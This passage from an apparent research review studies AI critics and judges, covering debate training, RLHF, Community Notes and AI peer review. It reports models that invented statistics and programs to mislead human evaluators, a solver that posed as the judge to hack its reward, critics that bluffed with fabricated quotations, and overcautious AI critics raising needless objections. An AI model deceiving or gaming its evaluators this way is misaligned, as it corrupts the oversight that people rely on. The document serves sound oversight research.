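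The June 2026 rewrite casts some doubt on how well even the stronger judges checked solutions. It reports recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge labels correctly. In the larger Qwen pairing, where judges had appeared to check almost every time, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Recall dropped partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view, although they were told to verify the solution themselves.

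If that is right, critiques improved the verdicts mainly because the critic knew more than the judge, and the same judge would also accept the critic's mistakes. The evidence for the first condition is therefore stronger than the evidence for the second. The two conditions also either both held or both failed in each of the five original pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

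Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on a critic for a new kind of work. A supervisor would take a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, measure whether the critic classifies them better than the judge does alone, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. The same test would work with human judges.

### Right answers abandoned under criticism

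These critics were trying to help, but those tested in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) were not. The paper calls the critic a "judge", but the model that wrote the answer acts as the judge of its own work, because it reads the critique and decides whether to change its answer. Its instructions were to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted.

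GPT-4o correctly answered 96.5% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy fell to 76.0% when a critic told it, without giving reasons, that its answer looked wrong, and to 54.6% when the critic cited invented studies and statistics.

The published figures also show how well models distinguished good criticism from bad. When the critic with the invented studies attacked only right answers, GPT-4o abandoned about 45% of those answers. When the critic attacked every answer, GPT-4o corrected 58% of its wrong answers. Whether the criticism was deserved therefore made only a modest difference to how often GPT-4o changed its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, abandoned only 3% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones.

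Both models were easier to mislead on harder material. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o gave up 58% of its right answers and o4-mini about 15%. More capable critics were more misleading. The accuracy of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 95.3% to 66.3% on the school questions when a copy of itself criticized its right answers, and to 57.2% when GPT-4.1 did.

Ming and colleagues built a tougher test, WAFER-QA, from 1,282 questions for which a web search had found evidence that seemed to support a wrong answer. One question is which product can be made with petroleum as a raw material. The right answer is plastic soda bottles, but the critic argues for aluminium cans, citing web pages as evidence that aluminium smelters use coke made from crude oil. This may be true, but it does not make petroleum a raw material of the can.

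Critiques of this kind cut the accuracy of most models by more than 50%. The main exception was o4-mini. Some questions may have more than one defensible answer, so some of the changed answers may not have been mistakes. Still, the result suggests that a critic can badly mislead a judge without inventing anything.

All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a way to train models to resist such pressure without ignoring all criticism. The training rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer after criticism and penalises it for abandoning a right one. Two small models trained this way answered science questions more accurately after criticism.

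### What training on human approval does

None of the experiments so far trained a model to persuade the judge it faced. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured the effect of rewarding human approval, or an automatic imitation of it, in training. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes per answer and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run them on their own inputs.

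For the questions, the team used two versions of the reward, one imitating people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage and the other chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
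|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Misses rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators were not trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

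The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. One cited made-up statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

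As a control, the researchers trained other models with a reward based on whether the output was correct. These models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training in general.

These models defended their own answers, and no critic or opponent took part. But a critic rewarded when people accept its critiques is under the same pressure to convince.

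### Training a critic to win

Adding a critic to the training might prevent this, because the critic has an incentive to expose the solver's tricks. The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* argued for answers the researchers had assigned. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team instead trained a model that wrote its own solutions to competition math problems.

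The same model wrote a solution as the solver and a critique of it as the critic. A weaker model that did not change during training judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

When the team trained the solver without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions, but after a while fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task. The solver learned to add passages in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

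With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team trained directly on the correct answers. The critic raised the peak by only about two points, but accuracy then held steady instead of falling. Without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, so this steadiness matters more than the higher peak.

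#### What the critic learned

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, training on the reward led it to behave the same way as a critic instructed to look for the strongest case against the solution.

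The team also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to a companion post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

Rebuttals became useful when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and this easily swayed the judge. When the solver could respond to the critic, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver's final accuracy nearly matched what it had reached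 with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

The solver's replies were not especially honest either, and they also used capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. A reply did not help with the stronger judge. Together with the results of Elasky and colleagues, this suggests that a reply matters most when a critic has learned to make false objections and the judge cannot easily check them.

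#### How debate training can both help and mislead

Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics in 2026. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The DeepMind paper adds that the critic did this with spurious critiques, and that reward hacking worsened as training continued. Both studies found that the solver improved, but they differ on what happened to the judge.

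Part of the explanation is that the DeepMind team restricted its critic. Without the word limit, the team also saw a critic dominate the game. The studies' problems also differed in difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues used problems that their solver could mostly solve already, and they limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution has fewer real errors to find as the solver improves. Once 75% of the final answers are right, the critic can win on that 75% only by misleading the judge.

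A solver can also improve while the judge gets worse, because training depends on how much more reward a right solution earns than a wrong one. Suppose that 75% of solutions are right, and compare two hypothetical judges:

| | Accepts right solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Extra reward for being right | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 76% |
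| Judge facing a harsh critic | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 53% |

The harsh critic makes the judge reject 60% of the right solutions, so anyone relying on the verdicts would be badly misled. But the solver now gains twice as much from being right, and may learn faster. Neither team has shown that this happened, though it explains how harmful critiques could accompany better solutions.

The DeepMind team openly accepts this trade-off. After training, it keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic. The companion post compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and says that it may lie, as long as the solver's answers end up correct. That may be a sensible way to train a solver, but it is a poor way to train a critic that people would rely on to check answers, because the critic learns to win by any means.

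The team had difficulty training a critic to be convincing only when it is right. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly itself, it learned to classify them well. The critic could recognise correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or slow to change its verdict.

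#### Whether the critic needs training at all

The research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then had the solver or the critic use whichever text the judge favoured most. Selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate on some tasks. Adding an ordinary critic prevented much of this loss, but selecting the critic's most damaging critiques brought almost no further gain. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming tasks and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

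This result, if it holds, suggests that a critic can be useful without any pressure to win. In the DeepMind team's early trials, however, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because long training, unlike selection among 50 solutions, can teach a solver a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic may then stop being useful. With only 28 questions, Arcadia Alignment could also have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic.

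The group's critics could not reason privately before writing, so they often named several flaws, found that these were not flaws after all, and only then identified a real one. The group reports that by then the judge had become suspicious and might not believe the one true objection.

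## Review of long texts and critics that supply missing context

A critic reviewing a long text often has no false sentence to point to. Take an invented paragraph from a report on a town's transport policy:

> Northfield made its buses free on 1 March. Between March and August, passengers took 30% more trips than in the same months of the previous year, and car traffic in the town centre fell by 8%. The scheme costs the council £2 million a year.

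Suppose every figure in the paragraph is correct, but it omits that traffic also fell by 8% in neighbouring towns that still charged fares. Most readers will conclude that free buses took cars off the road. The paragraph never claims this, and the omitted fact removes the main reason to believe it. A critic who supplies that fact and argues that its omission changes what the text conveys, without disputing any sentence in it, is making a context-adding critique.

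### Why a claim-by-claim check passes a misleading text

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content that implies something false or unsupported. A common way to check a long text is to split it into single claims and compare each one with a source. The Northfield paragraph would pass this check because its date, cost and both percentages are right. The check would miss the claim that free buses reduced traffic, because the paragraph implies it without stating it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text can preserve the truth of its statements but lose what they imply.

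*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test of this weakness. The test starts with 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with a correct summary. A language model split each summary into events and rewrote it with the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

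Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker rated a correct summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50%. The best checker, GPT-4o-mini reading each summary as a whole, scored 64.2%. FactScore, which checks claims one at a time, scored 50.5% with the same model. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the order of events, beat the other piece-by-piece methods by more than eight points. Current models would probably do better with whole texts than these older ones, but a better model would not fix a method that never looks at two claims together.

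### How a context-adding critique can mislead

A critic's claim that a text omits a fact may be wrong, because the critic invented the fact or overlooked it in the text. A judge could immediately reject an objection that the Northfield paragraph ignores the cost of the scheme, because the last sentence gives the cost. But in a forty-page report, the judge would have to find that sentence first.

A critique can also be accurate and still give no reason to change the verdict. For example, a critic might point out that the paragraph on free buses omits the bus company's name change in April, but no reader would think differently about free buses after learning this. A critic may also supply a fact that matters but leave out another that cancels it, which makes the critique as one-sided as the original text.

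Fact-checking will not catch a critique that misleads the judge by supplying a true but unimportant fact. Any text leaves out almost everything, so a critic can always find another true fact that is missing, whereas a critic looking for bugs eventually runs out. The judge has to decide whether the missing fact matters, and no test can settle that the way running a program can show whether it crashes.

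Two samples from Saunders and colleagues show how similar helpful and unhelpful critiques can look. In one, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it should mention that the setting is a video game. The critique was marked helpful, and the revised summary named the game. In the other, the critique said an answer left out a father's opposition to Noël Oakeshott's marriage. The model gave this critique a helpfulness score of 0.834, but a human labeller marked it unhelpful.

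A score of 0.834 means the model estimated the odds of a person accepting the critique at about five to one. The labeller's rejection does not show that the critique was false, because labellers gave one answer to a question about both validity and usefulness. A critique that pointed out a real but unimportant omission would get the same label as one that invented an omission. For a critic meant to supply context, these two failures need separate labels because they call for different remedies.

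#### How often models object to harmless omissions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, collected 6,000 news previews, each a headline and an image. They used 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing models. Half of the previews were misleading because of what they left out. One suggested a crackdown on illegal actors, while the full article stressed public concern about aggressive operations that affected ordinary immigrants.

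AI models labeled the previews by describing what a reader would understand from each preview alone and then from the full article. They called a preview misleading if the two descriptions differed substantially. The team kept only previews on which two models agreed, so the test leaves out the borderline cases that are hardest in practice. Human checkers confirmed more than 94% of the labels in the test set.

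The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the accuracy each model would have if only one preview in ten were misleading.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews flagged | Accuracy if 10% mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% | 81% |
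| 8B model trained on labels only | 75% | 7% | 91% |
| 8B model trained to compare the two readings | 88% | 16% | 84% |

Accepting every preview would give 90% accuracy. The reasoning version of the small model caught many more misleading previews than the ordinary version, but it also flagged about six times as many sound ones. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often treated minor, harmless differences as signs of deception. On the balanced test set, reasoning raised the small model's accuracy from 68% to 70%. A team that looked only at that figure would choose the reasoning version, even though it would do far worse than the ordinary version on mostly sound texts.

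### One paragraph from critique to verdict

Now suppose that traffic did not fall in the neighbouring towns and that the Northfield paragraph is sound. A critic objects:

> The paragraph omits that the council closed Mill Bridge, one of three roads into the centre, from 1 April to 31 August. The closure explains the fall in traffic, so readers should not conclude that free buses reduced it.

The critic's quotation from the council's notice is genuine. The bridge was shut for five of the six months, so the closure is a plausible explanation. A judge who stopped here might well raise a false alarm by rejecting the paragraph.

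The author replies by quoting the council's monthly traffic counts. Traffic fell by 7% in March, when the buses were already free and the bridge was still open. The critique was true and relevant, but it left out the one month that distinguishes the two explanations.

The judge can now estimate how much the closure might matter. If traffic is normally about equal in each month, an average fall of 8% over six months and a fall of 7% in March imply an average fall of 8.2% in the other five months, so the closure may account for about one percentage point. The judge accepts the paragraph's main implication and asks the author to mention the bridge. For long texts, amending a passage like this is often better than simply accepting or rejecting it. Li and colleagues, for example, corrected misleading headlines by adding at most three words.

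If the author had instead replied that the council announced the closure well in advance and put up clear diversion signs, the judge should have rejected that reply. Both claims might be true, but the bridge would still explain the traffic figures. The judge should ask which conclusion a reply changes, just as with a critique.

The author's successful reply could also have been misleading. If fuel prices had jumped in March, the critic would have had no further turn to point this out, and the judge would have missed a real flaw.

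### Context notes on social media

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses context-adding critiques on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have adopted versions of the system. In this report's terms, the note is the critique, the raters are its judges, and a note displayed on a sound post is a false alarm.

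#### How the rating system works

X's software treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

It estimates these quantities from the ratings and displays notes whose helpfulness is high enough. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Seventy left-leaning raters give a note 1, and thirty right-leaning raters give it 0. The note would win a majority vote easily. But its slant explains the whole pattern, adding 0.5 for one group and subtracting 0.5 for the other, so its helpfulness is zero. If all 100 raters had given it 1, its helpfulness would be 0.5. (The real software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.)

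This should stop a wrong note that appeals to only one political side. It does little to catch an error that both sides overlook, such as a source that does not support the note. A jury has the same weakness when its members all tend to miss the same errors.

#### How often notes are wrong

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,268 notes about health, half of which raters had approved and half of which they had rejected. GPT-4.1 checked whether each note cited relevant evidence and represented it faithfully. Of the approved notes, 75.2% passed both checks, compared with 44.3% of the rejected notes.

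About a quarter of the approved notes therefore failed, but a failed note can still flag a misleading post. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had linked COVID-19 vaccines to irreversible heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. Readers were right to distrust the post, but the note on it cited a page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines.

Two experts examined 89 approved notes that cited relevant evidence but misrepresented it. They found claims the source did not support, distorted or selective readings, and conclusions that went too far. Wu and colleagues infer that raters reward fluent writing over accuracy. But they did not vary the writing, and raters would make the same mistakes if they never opened the sources.

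These results give a rough estimate of how well the raters filter notes. The sample came from a larger collection in which raters had approved 2,971 health notes and rejected 742. If the sample's rates hold there, raters rejected about 36% of the notes that failed the checks (*w* in the earlier formula for replies) and 13% of those that passed (*t*). They rejected poorly supported notes more often than well-supported ones, but approved most of both.

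X leaves many more notes undisplayed because they get too few ratings. About 88% of health notes never reached a verdict for this reason, whether they were right or wrong.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at posts instead of sources. They collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify, and compared Grok's verdicts with the notes on the same posts.

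| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 9,785 | 9,257 |
| Received a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| Had such a note displayed, among posts that received one | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Had such a note displayed, among all posts | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Received a note defending the post | 5.0% | 6.6% |

Posts that Grok judged true made up about 29% of the posts that received a critical note and 19% of those on which X displayed one. The rating system was therefore more likely to display notes on posts that Grok judged false, but only moderately so. It displayed no note on 93% of the posts that Grok judged false. Neither study compared the system with a simple majority vote, so they cannot show how much of the filtering comes from requiring opposed raters to agree.

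Grok makes mistakes too, so the 19% is not an error rate. Wack and Warren cite an earlier test in which an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If Grok's errors are random, they make the two columns look more alike than they should, and the filter may be better than it appears.

Knowing for certain whether a post's main claim is true would not settle whether a context note on it was justified. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. An AI model classified 57% of these notes as calling the central claim false, which means that either the note or Grok was wrong. It classified another 37% as accepting or not contesting the central claim, but objecting to the framing, supplying missing context, correcting a detail or pointing out that the facts had since changed. Some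 of these may have told readers what they needed to know and others may be quibbles, but nobody has measured how many fall into each group.

#### Notes without a reply

Contributors can also write notes defending a post, and they wrote 2,981 of these on the posts in the study. X shows these notes to raters, so they can read a rebuttal before they decide. It never displays the notes under the post, so ordinary readers see only the critique.

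Wack and Warren suggest testing the public display of defences that meet the same standard as critical notes. The standard matters because if X displayed whichever defences people liked, it would probably protect misleading posts about as well as accurate ones. In their data, contributors defended posts that Grok judged false slightly more often than posts it judged true, perhaps because false posts attract more criticism to answer. Raters also chose "Helpful" in 62% of their ratings of defences of posts judged false, compared with 59% for posts judged true.

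#### Notes written by AI

AI systems now write a large share of X's Community Notes. X opened note-writing to bots in 2025, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts in the seven months to March 2026. In May, the publication Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of all notes.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such bot for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes higher ratings on average, although the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and those with more extreme views.

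Raters' tags suggest that the AI notes' distinctive weakness was raising unnecessary objections. Among ratings that were less than fully favourable, 36.6% of those for AI notes included the tag "not needed", compared with 25.7% of those for human notes. The shares tagged "incorrect" were closer, at 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Unnecessary notes often resulted from the bot taking a joke, satire or an opinion literally and correcting it, although it did decline to write notes for 29% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone.

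AI notes may also represent their sources better. In the study by Wu and colleagues, notes that OpenAI's o3 researched and wrote itself passed both checks about 90 to 94% of the time. Human annotators preferred its notes to human-written ones in 87 of 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 judged the automatic checks and may favour the way AI models write. All the posts had already attracted a human note, so the test did not include a set of sound posts that needed no note.

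People can object to an AI-written Community Note before X displays it. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. The notes' ratings improved most after Grok adopted an objection to the draft's main claim.

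That result is encouraging for replies to critics, since an objection to a draft note is a critique of a critique. But it comes from only 285 revisions and measures how helpful raters found the notes, not whether they were correct. Too few people took part for the system to work well, and the jointly written notes were displayed less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone.

### AI peer review

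Reviewers of scientific papers also critique long texts, and many of their objections are about omissions, such as a missing experiment or comparison. At the AI conference AAAI-26, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, covering 124 papers in a Harvard-run service that gives academics feedback before they submit to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without knowing who had written them. Former journal editors judged a sample in the same way. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

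A review with a lower error rate can still contain as many wrong objections if it makes more points. If a human review makes 10 points and 9% are wrong, it contains 0.9 wrong points on average. An AI review that makes 30 points with 3% wrong contains the same number and gives the author 20 more points to read. These figures are illustrative, but *Is AI review better than human review?* (Heng Li, 2026) describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points.

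Heng Li is mainly concerned about what happens when authors have to answer every comment. He also doubts the verdicts in King and Worthington's study, because AI models may reason similarly and the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. The objection about AI models applies more to the judges' preferences than to the count of incorrect claims, which King and Worthington made by comparing the reviews with the manuscripts. They also tested whether AI judges prefer AI writing by having human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

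According to Heng Li's summary of a survey of AAAI-26 authors, they preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length as the AI reviews' main faults. Raters also found nitpicking in AI notes on X, where an objection may be true but does not matter. The AAAI-26 authors did not have to reply to the AI reviews, and Heng Li expects that they would have liked the reviews less if they had.

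#### Whether authors' replies correct wrong reviews

In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) studied 3,900 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences that let authors reply to their reviewers. They used language models to split the reviews into single points and match each with the author's reply. When the author disputed a point, they used the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the case, to decide who was right.

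Authors exposed at least one error this way in 36.8% of reviews and 75.7% of papers. Most disputes arose because the reviewer misunderstood the paper or missed a detail. A false omission is an objection that a paper lacks something it contains, and the author is well placed to point to the right page.

Most individual objections were sound, however. The reviews made about 115,900 distinct points, and the team kept 108,600 of them as correct, which implies it rejected roughly 6%. Reviews often contain at least one error because each makes many points.

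Disagreements between reviewers exposed errors in only 7.6% of reviews. Authors may therefore be much better than other reviewers at catching a reviewer's mistakes. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because authors reply to most reviews, while two reviewers may never discuss the same point.

These figures are the closest available evidence that a reply corrects wrong critiques of long texts. They count wrong objections that authors successfully rebutted, but not correct objections that authors persuaded the senior reviewer to reject. If a wrong reply persuaded the senior reviewer, the method would record the correct objection as a reviewer's error. The figures also do not show that reviewers changed their scores or that any decision changed.

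Deng and colleagues also tested AI reviewers and found them less accurate than human reviewers and prone to making things up. King and Worthington found the opposite. The two studies used different models and instructions, and King and Worthington used a recent model at its highest reasoning setting. The CoCoReviewBench standard also consists of human opinions that remained after filtering, which may favour reviewers who write as people do.

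### Practical rules

None of the studies above tested a complete procedure for context-adding critiques with human judges, so each of the following rules rests partly on evidence from other tasks.

**Critics should quote their sources.** This recommendation has been tested for arguments about a hidden text, but it is only an inference for missing context. Verified quotations provided much of the benefit in the hidden-text debates. A link is not enough, since some health notes were approved even though their sources were unsuitable. The critic should quote both the sentence that contains the missing fact and the sentence in the text whose meaning that fact changes. Software can confirm that both quotations are genuine, but someone also has to read the surrounding text, because a genuine quotation can still mislead, as the Mill Bridge one did.

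**The critic should state which conclusion changes (inferred).** It should complete two sentences: "A reader will now conclude that…" and "With this fact, the reader would conclude that…". If the endings are the same, the omission does not matter, and the critic should report that nothing important is missing. This rule would have excluded the objection about the bus company's new name. In the closest test of the idea, Li and colleagues' small model caught more misleading previews after learning to compare the two readings (88% instead of 75%), but it also flagged more sound ones (16% instead of 7%). The rule may therefore help a judge dismiss trivial objections without making the critic raise fewer of them.

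**The text's defender should get one reply before the verdict.** Replies have been tested in other settings with mixed results, so their value here is inferred. They made almost no difference to human judges who could consult the story, but they helped a weakened model judge whose critic had learned to bluff. Peer review suggests authors can correct false claims about what a text omits. The person replying should know the text well, quote it, and be free to concede. When missing a flaw would be especially harmful, the critic should be able to answer the reply, because a defender with the last word can defeat true objections as well as false ones.

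**Measuring false alarms on sound texts.** A supervisor could take a set of complete, reliable texts and make two more versions of each, one missing an important sentence and the other missing an unimportant one. A good critic objects only to the version missing the important sentence. Judges would then give verdicts on all three versions, with and without the critiques, so that the supervisor can see how many bad objections they believe. This method has been tested with models and in related work with people, but its use with human judges of critiques that add context is an inference.

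The number of sound texts needed to test a critic depends on how common misleading texts are expected to be. Suppose one text in ten is misleading and the critic catches 80% of those. A judge who believes every objection then makes fewer mistakes than a judge who accepts every text, but only if the critic objects to fewer than 8.9% of the sound texts. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below that limit, a supervisor would need to test the critic on at least 33 sound texts and find no false alarms.
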